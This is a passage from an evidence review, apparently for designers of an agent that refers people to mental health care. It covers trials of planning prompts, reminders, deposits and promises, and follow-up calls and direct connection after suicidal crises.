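The meta-analysis by Oldham and colleagues covered ten strategies, including planning. Its 33 tests had an average effect of d = 0.38. Small studies with negative or zero effects seemed to be missing, and correcting for them with trim-and-fill (described in the previous section) lowered the average to 0.26.

They illustrate the uncorrected figure as a rise in attendance from 41% to 59%. Those percentages come from a formula that always places the two groups evenly on either side of 50%, so they don't describe any particular clinic. If 60% of patients would attend a first appointment anyway, the conversion in the previous section gives attendance of about 75% for an effect of 0.38 and 71% for 0.26.

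| Strategy | Tests | People | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of appointment time or therapist | 3 | 182 | 0.64 | 0.34 to 0.94 |
| Motivational interviewing | 3 | 208 | 0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| Preparation for therapy | 14 | 831 | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Information about the service or treatment | 2 | 485 | 0.42 | 0.24 to 0.61 |
| Telephone or postal reminder | 3 | 929 | 0.42 | 0.28 to 0.56 |
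| Case management | 2 | 199 | 0.41 | 0.13 to 0.69 |
| If-then plan | 1 | 390 | 0.26 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
| Imagining attending | 2 | 215 | 0.20 | −0.39 to 0.78 |
| Feedback to therapists on progress | 2 | 743 | 0.02 | −0.12 to 0.16 |
| Pre-assessment questionnaire | 1 | 240 | −0.26 | −0.52 to 0.00 |

Planning ranks seventh. When the reviewers compared strategies in pairs, only three did significantly better than planning, namely choice, preparation and motivational interviewing (a conversation that draws out a person's own reasons to change). Reminders did not do significantly better than planning. When the reviewers compared each strategy with all the others combined, none of the top eight did significantly better.

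The exact order is uncertain because planning's place in it depends on a single trial, but that trial was larger than most of the others and got top marks on all three of the reviewers' quality ratings. Many of the preparation trials had fewer than 70 participants, and small trials tend to produce inflated effects. The evidence for choice is stronger, since two of its three trials also got top marks. In both, patients could pick the date and time of their first appointment (d = 0.88 and 0.54). Picking a time makes a patient think about when they can go, so choice may work partly as a planning prompt.

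The time an intervention takes also matters. Motivational interviewing took three one-hour sessions in one trial, and case management took about ten hours of staff time in another. A reminder takes a few minutes at most. In the largest reminder trial, with 686 patients in New Zealand, a telephone prompt before the first appointment raised attendance (d = 0.47). Reminders may do less to keep people in therapy once they have started. Oldham and colleagues cite a study in which telephone reminders had no effect on drop-out.

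### Planning prompts by text message

Many clinics already send reminders, so a planning prompt has to add something to them. A large English trial tested whether it does, but the results seem to be unpublished. The Behavioural Insights Team, a company that applies psychology to public policy, ran the trial in the National Health Service's talking-therapy programme, then called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies. Patients there missed roughly 11% of appointments. According to the trial's register entry, ISRCTN's *A randomised controlled trial to measure the impact of behavioural SMS reminders* (2018), the organisers expected about 10,000 patients at three services to take part.

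Patients received one of three texts a day or two before each appointment. One was the usual reminder, another prompted them to plan, and the third told them their therapist had booked the appointment for them. The Health Research Authority's *Reducing missed appointments in psychological therapy services* states that all three groups would receive the same number of messages, so any difference would have come from the wording. With about 3,300 patients in each group, the trial would probably have detected a fall in missed appointments from 11% to 9%.

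The trial was due to finish in September 2018, and the team intended to publish a year later. The ISRCTN record has included a participant information sheet since November 2025 but still lists no results. Trials go unpublished for many reasons, so the missing results are only weak evidence that the prompt failed.

Even a clear failure would have been weak evidence about if-then plans. Patients were asked by text to take a moment to make sure they could attend, but not to link a situation to an action. They also already had appointments, which they usually kept.

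The same company did publish a companion trial, *A randomised controlled trial to measure the impact of supportive text messages* (Flahavan, Flahavan and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 17,065 new patients at six talking-therapy services. Half received only the usual communications, including reminders. The other half also received texts while they waited, mostly to tell them that staff were working on their appointment. Planning was a minor part of the package, as only two of the nine texts contained the request to "make plans to be available".

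About 49% of the control group attended two or more treatment sessions, and the extra texts raised this by 1.7 percentage points. The recovery rate was 24% in both groups. Busy staff scheduled the texts by hand, and patients received only about half of the intended texts, so the full series might work better. However, the control group received fewer messages overall, and Flahavan and colleagues acknowledge that the number of texts may have mattered more than their content.

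*Using Nudges to Reduce Missed Appointments in Primary Care and Mental Health* reports a less encouraging trial with American veterans. Researchers added short messages to appointment letters. Some gave specific instructions on what to do, and others described what most patients do or what happens when someone misses an appointment. The messages did not significantly reduce missed appointments among the 9,420 mental health patients, who had 38,945 appointments in total.

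### Screening and vaccination

The most impressive result for a single health action comes from Sheeran and Orbell (2000), in *Using implementation intentions to increase attendance for cervical cancer screening*. They asked some of the women at a medical practice to write down when, where and how they would make an appointment. Of these women, 92% attended screening, compared with 69% of those who made no plan.

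The gains were smaller when researchers tried planning prompts on whole workforces. Milkman and colleagues (2011) studied 3,272 employees of an American company that offered free flu vaccination at work. Every employee received a letter listing the clinic times. Among those who received only this information, 33.1% got the vaccine. Adding a prompt to write down a date raised the rate by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Prompting employees to write down both a date and a time raised it by a statistically significant 4.2 points.

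In 2013, Milkman and colleagues reported a similar trial with 11,918 employees who were due for a colonoscopy. All received a reminder by post, and for some it included a prompt to write down the details of their appointment. Of those who received the prompt, 7.2% had the procedure, compared with 6.2% of the others. A colonoscopy takes much more effort than a flu vaccine, and people have to arrange it themselves, so in that respect it is more like a referral.

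In *Do planning prompts suggesting a default plan increase follow-through?*, Kuan, Milkman and colleagues went further and suggested specific plans to people. They ran two text-message trials with customers of a large American pharmacy chain. In the first, with 1,020,347 people, every message encouraged the recipient to plan a flu vaccination. Some messages asked which day, time and pharmacy would work, while others proposed them, for example Saturday at noon at a particular branch. The proposed time was either a popular one or the day and time of the person's last vaccination.

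Proposing a time raised vaccinations by 2.4% in relative terms. If about 11% of people would have had the vaccine anyway, that is roughly a quarter of a percentage point, or one more vaccination for every 360 or so people. In the second trial, with 986,145 people, the researchers compared a proposed plan for a COVID-19 booster with a message saying that a booster was waiting, and again found a small relative gain. Such gains are worthwhile for a pharmacy because the new wording costs nothing to send.

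The proposed times do not seem to have worked as the theory of if-then plans would predict. Among people who got vaccinated, 98% did not follow the suggested day and time. Kuan and colleagues think the suggestion made scheduling feel easier. Consistent with this, 0.92% of people who received a proposed time booked through the link in the message, compared with 0.70% of those who had to think of their own. An agent that proposes a time for a call might therefore help someone even if they call at a different time.

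Neither trial isolates the effect of asking people to plan. In the first, everyone received a planning prompt, and in the second, the new message contained both a prompt and a proposed time.

### When people can act on any day

Planning prompts seem to have little effect on things people can do whenever they like. In *The limits of simple implementation intentions*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) recruited 877 members of a gym in the American Midwest. One group chose the days and times they would exercise over the next two weeks, and could have these sent to their calendars. The other group recalled when they had exercised over the previous two weeks.

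The planners averaged 2.3 visits and the others 2.6. The confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 2%, so a useful benefit is very unlikely. The members had filled in the form with some care, as they were 21 percentage points more likely to visit on a day they had planned than on other days. But they had apparently chosen days when they would probably have gone anyway, and they planned more visits than they made. *Theory-Based Interventions Combining Mental Simulation and Planning Techniques to Improve Physical Activity* reports a similar failure, with almost identical attendance at a fitness centre among people who had made plans and people who had not.

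Carrera and colleagues suggest several explanations. People who already exercise have routines, and a plan may only describe them. A planned visit on Tuesday may replace one they would have made on Wednesday. A cue may also be weaker when there are many other chances to act. Carrera and colleagues note that in the 2011 flu trial, the prompt worked at sites that offered vaccination on a single day but not at sites that offered it on several days.

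Following through on a referral usually takes a single action, which makes the gym results less worrying. But referrals differ in how long the opportunity lasts. A first appointment at ten on Thursday is like the one-day flu clinic, because a person who misses it loses the chance. A crisis line open at all hours has no deadline, so a person can always put off the call. If the flu result applies here, a planning prompt should help more with appointments than with helplines, although none of these trials compared the two.

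### How much room a prompt has

One way to compare the trials is by the share of would-be non-attenders who came because of the prompt. In the 2007 psychotherapy trial, 37% of the control group did not attend and the plan raised attendance by 12 percentage points, so it brought in about a third of would-be non-attenders (12 out of 37).

| Trial | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Gain in points | Share of non-attenders gained |
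|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical screening, 2000 | 69% | 92% | 23 | 74% |
| First psychotherapy appointment, 2007 | 63% | 75% | 12 | 32% |
| First session of group course, 2018 | 48.9% | 62.2% | 13.3 (not significant) | 26% |
| Flu vaccination, date and time, 2011 | 33.1% | 37.3% | 4.2 | 6% |
| Colonoscopy, 2013 | 6.2% | 7.2% | 1.0 | 1% |

The prompts helped most where the majority of people would have gone without them. A low rate often means that few people want to go, so prompts may have little effect. Someone who has decided against a colonoscopy will not change their mind after being asked by letter to give a date. The psychotherapy patients had accepted a referral and received an appointment, so many of those who missed it had probably meant to attend.

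An invented example shows how this limits a prompt. Suppose that a service refers 100 people. Forty go without any prompt, another 20 intend to go but fail, and the remaining 40 never meant to go. A prompt that rescues a quarter of the 20 adds five people, so completion rises from 40% to 45%. Even a perfect prompt could only raise it to 60%. In general:

gain = share who intend to go but fail × share of those people whom the prompt rescues

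The first of these shares depends on how firm people's intentions are. *Effectiveness of behavior change techniques to address barriers to follow-up colonoscopy* cites a study in which 82.2% of people who said they would "definitely" attend an endoscopy did, compared with 59.9% of those who said "probably". A prompt could raise attendance more in the second group, but their motivation is weaker, and if-then plans work best for people with strong motivation.

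The formula also gives reason for caution about the 2007 trial. If the plan had worked for only a quarter of the people who meant to go but would otherwise have failed to, a gain of 12 points would require 48 such people in every 100, but only 37 in every 100 of the control group stayed away. Either the plan worked unusually well, helping at least about a third of these people, or the true gain is smaller than 12 points.

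Field trials also tend to find smaller effects than laboratory experiments because the comparison group usually gets something useful. Flahavan and colleagues compared their texts with ordinary reminders, which already prevented much of the forgetting. A planning prompt from an agent will look more effective when the comparison group gets only a telephone number than when it also gets a reminder the next day. The second comparison is the fairer test of planning, since a reminder costs no more than a planning prompt.

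People also have to read the prompts for them to work. If only half of the 100 people in the example read theirs, and those who do are no more likely than the others to benefit, the gain falls from five percentage points to two and a half. A trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point gain, and about 6,000 in each to detect the smaller one.

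## Promises, deposits and other commitment devices

A plan settles when and where someone will act, but they can drop it without penalty. A commitment device is an arrangement that a person makes now to add a penalty for failing to act later, such as losing money, reputation or self-respect. For example, a woman might give a friend £50 that she gets back only after she has been to the clinic, or a man might tell his sister that he will ring the clinic on Tuesday, expecting her to ask about it.

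A reminder brings a task back to mind but doesn't make failing to do it any worse. An incentive paid by someone else changes what a person stands to gain, but failing leaves them no poorer. Real arrangements often combine these approaches. A clinic appointment, for example, fixes a time, usually comes with a reminder, and creates a mild obligation to the staff expecting the patient.

Hard commitment devices carry a penalty that someone enforces, such as losing a deposit. With soft devices, such as a promise or an agreement to report back, the only penalty is embarrassment or self-reproach. Economists expect people to want either kind if they know they tend to put things off. People who don't know this about themselves will see no need for one.

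### Staking money

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a deposit contract with 2,000 smokers in the southern Philippines. A bank offered 781 of them a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Customers who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. The average customer put in about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income.

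Only 83 (11%) of the smokers offered an account opened one, and 66% of account holders failed to quit. But smokers who got the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass a surprise test at 12 months, when they no longer had money at stake. The range reflects different assumptions about people who did not take the test. In the control group, between 9% and 15% had stopped smoking by then.

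The money at stake may not explain the whole effect. Most customers could also have a bank employee visit each week to collect deposits, and J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by a research network that runs trials on poverty, notes that nobody knows how much the visits contributed. The visits did make the account more attractive. In the first two rounds of recruitment, smokers were chosen at random to be offered visits, and about 22% of them signed up, compared with 4% of those who would have had to take their deposits to a branch. Karlan was also president of stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

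Deposits may also make the effect of an incentive last longer. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015), in *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, ran a trial at a large American company. Staff in the experimental group received free gym membership and $10 per visit, according to Chicago Policy Review's *More Money, More Pounds (Off)*. The payments lasted four weeks and had only small lasting effects. When they ended, the researchers offered some staff a contract that let them stake their own money on continuing to exercise. The change in exercise lasted longer in this group, and the difference was still detectable several years later.

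Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2024) report in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* that take-up of the gym contract was again low, at 12%, and that 27% of those who signed lost money. A contract like this may be better suited to a patient who keeps dropping out of therapy than to one who has a single phone call to make.

### Why an effect among takers can mislead

People who accept a deposit contract tend to be more motivated than those who decline. In the Philippines, 74% of smokers who opened a deposit account had said beforehand that they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined. Comparing account holders with other smokers therefore reflects this difference in motivation as well as the effect of the deposit.

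In the third and largest round of recruitment, 11.5% of the 515 people offered an account had quit at 12 months, compared with 8.5% of the control group, counting everyone without a test result as a smoker. This gain of three percentage points was not statistically significant in this round alone. Comparing only the account holders, 18.4% of whom had quit, with the control group would make the gain look like ten points.

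The deposits cannot explain all of that gain. Three percentage points among 515 people is about 15 extra people who quit, but only nine account holders passed the test. The rest must be due to chance or to an effect on people who declined the account. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the account may have encouraged some smokers to try to quit.

To apply the same reasoning to referrals, suppose that 400 of 1,000 referred people would attend without any intervention. A service offers all of them a deposit contract, and 100 accept. They are keener than average, so 60 of them would have attended anyway, and the deposit raises this to 75. Of the 900 who decline, 340 (38%) attend.

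Comparing the 75% with the 38% suggests a benefit of 37 percentage points. The true benefit to the people who accepted is 15 points, and total completion rises only from 400 to 415, or 1.5 points. If the offer has no effect on people who decline it:

gain among everyone offered = share who accept × gain among those who accept

In the example, this is 10% × 15 points, or 1.5 points. A trial would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. An offer could also do harm if it put off some of the people who declined it.

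### Commitments to attend care

Very few randomised trials have tested whether deposits get people to attend care. Derksen and colleagues list 13 studies of hard commitment devices for health, including their own, and most concern smoking, drinking, diet or exercise. Only two of the studies measured visits to a health service, and neither involved mental health care.

In *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health* (2017), Bai, Handel and colleagues offered people with high blood pressure in rural India commitment contracts for preventive doctor visits. The sample was 1,725 adults, according to J-PAL's *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health in India*. Take-up was high for some versions of the contract, but the published version of the paper reports no effect on visits or health. Many people paid for a contract, did not go and lost their money. Bai and colleagues think these patients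 knew themselves well enough to want a commitment but overestimated how well it would work.

The trial by Derksen and colleagues was more successful. It compared a hard commitment device with a soft one among 1,232 men at high risk of HIV, recruited in bars in Zomba, Malawi, where testing is free and clinics rarely make appointments. Every man received a small voucher to redeem at a clinic. Some could also stake $1.38, about half a day's typical income, on visiting one. Others could book a test at a time and place of their choice, and received a reminder call two days before.

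In the control group, 11% of the men had a test. Offering a deposit raised this by 8 percentage points, and offering an appointment raised it by 16. Offering both raised it by 18, which was not significantly more than the appointment alone. Of the men who made a deposit and were not offered an appointment, 64% lost their money. The deposit also led some men to come in, collect their money and leave without a test, so a deposit that is returned for turning up may raise attendance more than it raises the use of care.

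The reminder call probably explains part of the appointment's effect. But of the men who had a test after the call, 71% came on the day of their appointment. A reminder alone should have produced visits spread over the following days, so these men may have felt that someone was expecting them.

The appointment raised testing by about 20 points among men who had asked for a deposit contract but not received one, and by nine points among men who had not wanted one. This fits the theory that commitments work best for people who know they put things off. Nearly all the men (94%) had said they were willing to have a test at some point, so most already intended to get tested. Derksen and colleagues cite another trial in which appointments did not increase COVID-19 vaccination among people who were very hesitant. A commitment is therefore unlikely to help someone who has decided against treatment.

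### Promises without money

In 2012, Martin, Bassi and Dunbar-Rees published a study of missed appointments at two English general practices. According to BBC News' *Simple measures 'cut NHS missed appointments'*, staff spent one month asking patients to write down their own appointment times, and missed appointments fell to 18% below the average of the previous six months. When staff asked patients who booked by phone to repeat the details back, missed appointments fell by 3.5% compared with the month before.

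These are relative reductions in a small number. Patients missed 4,200 appointments at the practices in the previous year, or about 350 a month out of more than 10,000. If the baseline months were typical, an 18% reduction is about 63 fewer missed appointments, and a 3.5% reduction is about 12, which could easily be chance.

The study had no control group. It compared the same practices before and after the change, so the weather, a school holiday or a new receptionist could have caused some of the fall in missed appointments. They rose again when the practices stopped the measures for a month, which makes it more believable that the measures had an effect. But writing down a time also helps people remember it, so the study cannot show that patients felt committed.

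In *Commitments increase preparedness for floods*, Howe, Vargas-Sáenz and McNeill tested a promise in a randomised trial of 774 Australians. In an online survey about flood preparations, they asked roughly half of the participants to commit to at least one further step, such as preparing an emergency plan. Of those asked, 74% agreed. This is encouraging for conversational agents, because people made the promise to a web page rather than to a person.

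Two weeks later, preparedness had risen by 0.54 points in the group invited to commit and by 0.30 in the other group, on a scale from −4 to 4. The difference is about 0.15 standard deviations. The difference in what people actually did may be smaller, because preparedness was self-reported. The researchers also excluded people who did not finish both surveys. If the request to commit made some less willing people drop out, the rest of that group would look better prepared.

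The trial does not isolate the effect of the promise either, because the researchers also asked people to put a time for the task in their diaries. Among those who broke their commitment, 63% said they had forgotten, so a message from an agent the next day might have helped.

| Trial | Device | Accepted | Lost their stake | Effect on everyone offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giné and colleagues | Deposit on quitting smoking | 11% | 66% | 3.4 to 5.7 points |
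| Royer and colleagues | Deposit on gym visits | 12% | 27% | 17% more weekly gym users than with the incentive alone |
| Bai and colleagues | Four deposit contracts for doctor visits | 14% to 39% | 62% to 77% | None detected |
| Derksen and colleagues | Deposit on a clinic visit | 49% | 64% | 8 points |
| Derksen and colleagues | Appointment for an HIV test | 65% | No stake | 16 points |
| Howe and colleagues | Promise to prepare for a flood | 74% | No stake | About 0.15 standard deviations |

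### Asking how likely someone is to act

Asking people whether they intend to do something, or how likely they are to do it, can make them more likely to do it, even if they aren't asked for a promise. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. A trial on the online platform Koko asked users how likely they were to use a crisis service, and the question itself might have influenced some of them.

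Wood, Conner and Miles (2016), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, found an average effect of d = 0.24 across 116 published tests. If 40% of people would complete a referral anyway, an effect of this size would raise that to about 51%, using the same conversion as earlier. One proposed explanation is that people feel uncomfortable if they predict they will act and then don't, which would make the question a mild commitment device. But Wood and colleagues found little support for this or the other explanations they examined.

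The effect looks much smaller in randomised trials on health. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, pooled 43 trials with more than 100,000 people and found an average effect of 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). An effect of that size would raise completion from 40% to about 43%. They also found signs of publication bias.

They looked separately at six trials that had registered their methods in advance, rather than correcting the average statistically. Registration makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result or switch to a more favourable outcome measure afterwards. The average effect was −0.02 in these trials (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04) and 0.09 in the other 37.

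Miles and colleagues still consider the effect genuine, partly because it was 0.07 in the trials with the soundest methods. But we can't tell from the methods of published trials how many others went unpublished, so the registered trials are probably the better guide. Their results varied a good deal, and some questions may work better than others. Still, even an average effect at the top of their confidence interval would raise a completion rate of 40% by less than two percentage points. An agent that asks "How likely are you to call?" may learn something useful from the answer, but the question alone will probably not get many people to call.

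### Asking a distressed person to commit

An agent that has just given someone a clinic's number could ask, "Will you call today, and may I check tomorrow?" This combines a promise with an agreement to report back, and the next day's message serves as a reminder.

There is a reasonable case for asking users to make a promise, since most people in the flood trial were willing to make one and nobody loses money by breaking it. If the user forgot, the follow-up message gives them another chance. If the clinic's line was busy, the agent can find out and suggest a better time.

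A promise adds something to a reminder only if breaking it feels bad, and many people will break it. Among the Lifeline callers in the first section, 15.8% of those referred to a new provider went. If an agent persuaded 100 such people to promise, and the promise doubled that rate, about 32 would reach a service instead of 16, and the other 68 would have broken a promise. Someone who already feels like a failure may take this as further proof, and may avoid the agent the next day because they expect it to ask whether they went.

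How often this happens is unknown. Derksen and colleagues acknowledge that men who missed their appointments may have felt ashamed, but did not measure shame. They also consider that shame may have brought some men to the clinic later. Shame might work differently in someone who is depressed or suicidal.

None of the deposit or promise trials described here recruited people because they were in distress. The closest evidence comes from the planning trials with people waiting for psychological treatment, but none of those patients had to promise anything.

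A sensible compromise is to keep the follow-up but soften the promise. The agent could ask, "Would it help if I asked tomorrow how it went? It's fine if you haven't called by then." This puts less pressure on the person to act, but the evidence that such pressure works is weak, and the person still gets a reminder. The agent should offer this only if it can send the message, and should accept a refusal without asking again.

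A firmer commitment may suit users who ask for one, since the appointments in Malawi worked best for men who wanted to be held to a commitment. Deposits are much harder to justify. Across the health studies that Derksen and colleagues list, an average of 65% of people lost the money they had staked, and a depressed person might lose theirs because of the illness that led to the referral. For someone in immediate danger, even a sincere promise to call tomorrow is not enough, and the agent should try to put them in touch with a person straight away.

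## Follow-up after discharge and direct connection to a service

Referred people who have made a plan or a promise still have to contact the service. Hospital staff often take over some of that work by telephoning people after discharge, helping with practical problems and sometimes booking the appointment. Some services make the first call, so the person only has to answer it.

In direct connection, the referrer books the appointment, makes the call or passes on the person's details so that the service gets in touch. It is called a warm handoff if it includes a personal introduction, such as a nurse taking a patient to meet a therapist. Direct connection has greatly increased enrolment in telephone counselling for smokers. The evidence is much less consistent for people leaving hospital after a suicidal crisis.

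### From the safety plan to the first appointment

Many programmes for suicidal patients start with a safety plan, which a clinician helps the patient write before discharge. *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a prioritised list, in the person's own words, of coping strategies and supports to use before or during a crisis. The list can include mental health professionals and urgent care services, according to the US National Institute of Mental Health's summary *Brief Suicide Prevention Interventions in Acute Care Settings*. A safety plan works a little like an if-then plan because it ties a service's number to the situation in which the person would need it.

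The next step is a series of follow-up calls, in which the caller usually asks how the person is, goes through the safety plan with them and finds out whether they have started treatment. The US Department of Veterans Affairs now uses this approach across its 140 health care systems, and *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population* explains that staff keep calling until the veteran is engaged in mental health care. If a programme stops after a fixed number of calls, the people who most need another call may not get one.

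Some programmes also address obstacles to getting care. In ACTION-J, a Japanese trial, case managers coordinated appointments with psychiatrists and family doctors, referred people to social services and encouraged them to stay in treatment. In an earlier trial from 1995, a nurse visited patients at home if they had missed an outpatient appointment. *Active contact and follow-up interventions to prevent repeat suicide attempts* (Inagaki, Kawashima and colleagues, 2019) describes both trials.

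In *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt*, only seven interventions (44%) stressed connecting patients to follow-up treatment. One of the seven, the Crisis Care Clinic, gave families a case manager who scheduled appointments and helped them navigate the mental health system. If booking appointments raises attendance, an average across all brief interventions will understate the effect of a programme like this one.

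### Which parts an agent could copy

| What staff do | What it takes | Could an agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety plan with the person | Questions in a set order and a record of the answers | Mostly, though judging risk is harder |
| Check back within days | Permission and a way to reach the person | Yes |
| Help with obstacles | Current local information on costs, hours and transport | Partly |
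| Book the appointment | Access to the service's calendar | Yes, if the service allows it |
| Visit someone who missed an appointment | A nurse with a car | No |
| Introduce the person to the next clinician | A colleague who is free to meet them | It could join two people on a call |

The table doesn't show who does these things, which may matter a good deal. In the trial by Weinstock and colleagues, the clinician who wrote the safety plan with each participant also made the calls, and worked for a community mental health centre. People who would ignore a call from a stranger may answer one from someone they have met. They may also find it easier to attend a service if they know somebody who works there.

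NIMH notes that promoting connectedness, through contact with clinicians and with the patient's community, was the most common component of the interventions in one large review. If follow-up helps because patients feel that a particular person cares, an agent that sends the same messages on the same days will achieve less. Testing this would require comparing identical follow-up from a known clinician, an unknown clinician and an agent, which none of the studies in this section did.

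### Two meta-analyses with different answers

*Association of Suicide Prevention Interventions With Subsequent Suicide Attempts*, a large 2020 meta-analysis by Doupnik, Rudd and colleagues, covers 14 studies with 4,270 patients. Brief interventions in hospitals, emergency departments and similar settings raised the odds that patients reached a service (pooled odds ratio 3.04, 95% confidence interval 1.79 to 5.17). If 40% of patients would reach a service without an intervention, about 67% would with one.

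Six years later, Homan and colleagues pooled six trials and found an odds ratio of 2.25, with an interval from 0.71 to 7.17. Starting from the same 40%, that would mean a rise to 60%, but the interval includes anything from a fall to 32% to a rise to 83%. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and concluded that there was no reliable evidence of an effect.

The two results are compatible, since the earlier interval lies entirely inside the later one. The 2026 estimate is too imprecise to show that the interventions fail.

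The results differ partly because the two reviews covered different patients. Doupnik and colleagues included people of any age who were at risk of suicide, whether or not they had made an attempt. Homan and colleagues included only adults who had attempted suicide. A parent can take a 14-year-old to an appointment, so linkage to care may be easier to improve among young people.

The interventions also differed. Those in the 2020 review included care coordination, such as scheduling appointments and working with families to remove barriers. In the 2026 review, nine trials aimed to improve linkage, and six of these used only remote contact, such as telephone calls, letters or postcards. One of them, from 1993, tested a green card that encouraged patients to seek help, which is a much weaker intervention than booking them an appointment.

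Studies can define linkage in different ways. Homan and colleagues defined it as engagement with a mental health care provider, as opposed to a return to hospital, and the trials followed people for an average of 11 months. By then, some people in the control group will have found care by themselves, so an intervention that gets people to a service months earlier could be valuable and still show little difference. Counting first visits in the first month, or appointments booked, would give a more favourable result.

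Finally, the six trials had very different results. I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was about 90%, so the average does not predict what any one programme will achieve.

Small trials with low results also seemed to be missing. Trim-and-fill, the correction described earlier, cut the odds ratio from 2.25 to 1.09, which would raise completion from 40% to only 42%. Six trials are too few for the correction to be reliable. (The paper prints the lower limit of the corrected interval as −0.26, which is impossible for an odds ratio. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because 0.26 fits the other figures.)

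### Fewer attempts without more treatment

Homan and colleagues did find fewer repeat suicide attempts across 23 trials, with an odds ratio of 0.72 (0.54 to 0.95). They rated this as moderate-certainty evidence in their abstract. A trim-and-fill correction moved the odds ratio to 0.84, which was not significant, but they considered the correction unstable because the trials varied so much.

ACTION-J had similar results. Within six months of the first attempt, 6.0% of the people with a case manager had made another, compared with 11.9% of those who received enhanced usual care. After 18 months the gap was smaller, at 14.5% compared with 18.4%. In the 1995 trial with home visits, 10.7% of the nurse's group made another attempt, compared with 17.4% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance.

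One explanation is that follow-up protects people directly. Homan and colleagues suggest that it may work mainly through psychosocial effects rather than by getting more people into treatment, and mention that staying in contact may ease isolation and shame. If they are right, judging an agent by attendance alone would understate the benefit of checking on people after a crisis. Higher attendance would also not be enough to show that an agent has made people safer.

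### Children and adolescents

The results for young people look almost the opposite. *Interventions for self-harm and suicidality in paediatric emergency departments* (Radunz, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) summarises five systematic reviews covering 14 studies. Three of the reviews concluded that emergency department interventions increase linkage to outpatient care, and three found no effect on suicide attempts or related outcomes.

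The three favourable reviews are not independent, because all of them include the trials by Asarnow and colleagues (2011) and Wharff and colleagues (2019). Radunz and colleagues rated four of the five reviews as critically low in quality and the other as low. The samples were also small, and a small trial can easily miss a real reduction in something as infrequent as a suicide attempt.

Effective programmes commonly included follow-up contact, and in one review all of them included a telephone call after discharge. However, calls may have been just as common in the programmes that failed. Another review found that engagement was best when contact began within seven days, and a third found benefits with follow-up lasting up to a month. These findings support early contact, but not on any particular day.

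Two of the reviews also favoured involving the family, although this is not always appropriate. Parents can make appointments, drive the child to them and notice when the child stops going. An agent that talks to a teenager alone has no parent to do these things. It could offer to help the teenager tell a parent, but some teenagers need help partly because of a parent.

### Safety planning with calls in two settings

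*Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care*, by Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018), is the best-known study of safety planning with follow-up. It compared 1,186 patients at veterans' emergency departments that offered the programme with 454 patients at departments that gave usual care. Staff in the programme wrote a safety plan with each patient, then phoned at least twice to check on suicide risk, revise the plan and help the patient start treatment.

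Over the next six months, 3.0% of the patients in the programme and 5.3% of the others showed suicidal behaviour. Patients in the programme also had about twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment (odds ratio 2.06, 95% confidence interval 1.57 to 2.71). If 40% would have attended without the programme, about 58% would attend with it.

This was a cohort comparison rather than a randomised trial. Hospitals that adopted the programme may have had keener staff or shorter waiting lists, and either could have raised attendance even without the extra calls. Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers have measured. The result for suicidal behaviour is also based on 60 people, 36 in one group and 24 in the other.

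Weinstock and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 800 adults in two American jails who had attempted suicide in the past month or had suicidal thoughts with some intent to act. The analysis covers the 655 who were released. Everyone received standard care plus a year of monitoring and emergency referral. Half were also assigned a safety planning session in jail and calls during the six months after release, with a target of four and a maximum of eight.

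People in the safety planning group averaged 1.82 suicide events per year, 42% fewer than the 3.11 in the control group. These events included attempts, preparatory acts and hospital admissions. About the same share of each group had at least one event (55% and 53%). The reduction came from fewer people having many events. In the safety planning group, 3.5% had ten or more, compared with 8.6% of the control group.

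The researchers had expected safety planning to work mainly by increasing treatment, so at each follow-up interview they asked how many outpatient mental health and substance use visits people had made. The number of visits did not differ significantly between the groups. Adjusting for these visits did not shrink the programme's effect on suicide events either, although it should have if extra treatment were responsible.

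Several things could explain why the calls did not raise attendance. Many participants already knew how to get care, since 73% had received outpatient treatment in the previous year. The control group's monitoring and emergency referrals may have brought some of them into treatment. In the safety planning group, 86% took at least one call but only 27% completed four. People leaving jail may also face problems that a telephone call cannot solve, such as homelessness.

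The study with the stronger design found no gain in treatment, while the veterans' study found a sizeable one. The difference in setting could explain this, but so could the veterans' study's lack of randomisation. An agent's designers would be unwise to expect a safety plan and a few calls to double the odds of treatment.

### Passing on the smoker's number

Telephone quitlines offer free counselling to smokers, but most smokers who are told about one never call it. Under the older approach, Ask-Advise-Refer, clinic staff ask patients whether they smoke, advise them to stop and give them a card with the quitline's number. In Ask-Advise-Connect, staff replace the card with an offer to send the patient's details to the quitline through the electronic health record, and the quitline calls the patient within 48 hours, according to the University of Utah's *Improving Tobacco Cessation Program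 Utilization*.

*Ask-Advise-Connect* (Vidrine, Shete and colleagues, 2013) compared connecting smokers directly to a quitline with handing them a card, in ten family practice clinics that were randomly assigned to one approach or the other. At the Connect clinics, 7.8% of all identified smokers enrolled in treatment, compared with 0.6% at the clinics that handed out cards (The ASCO Post, *Study Shows New Approach Connecting Smokers to Quit Lines*).

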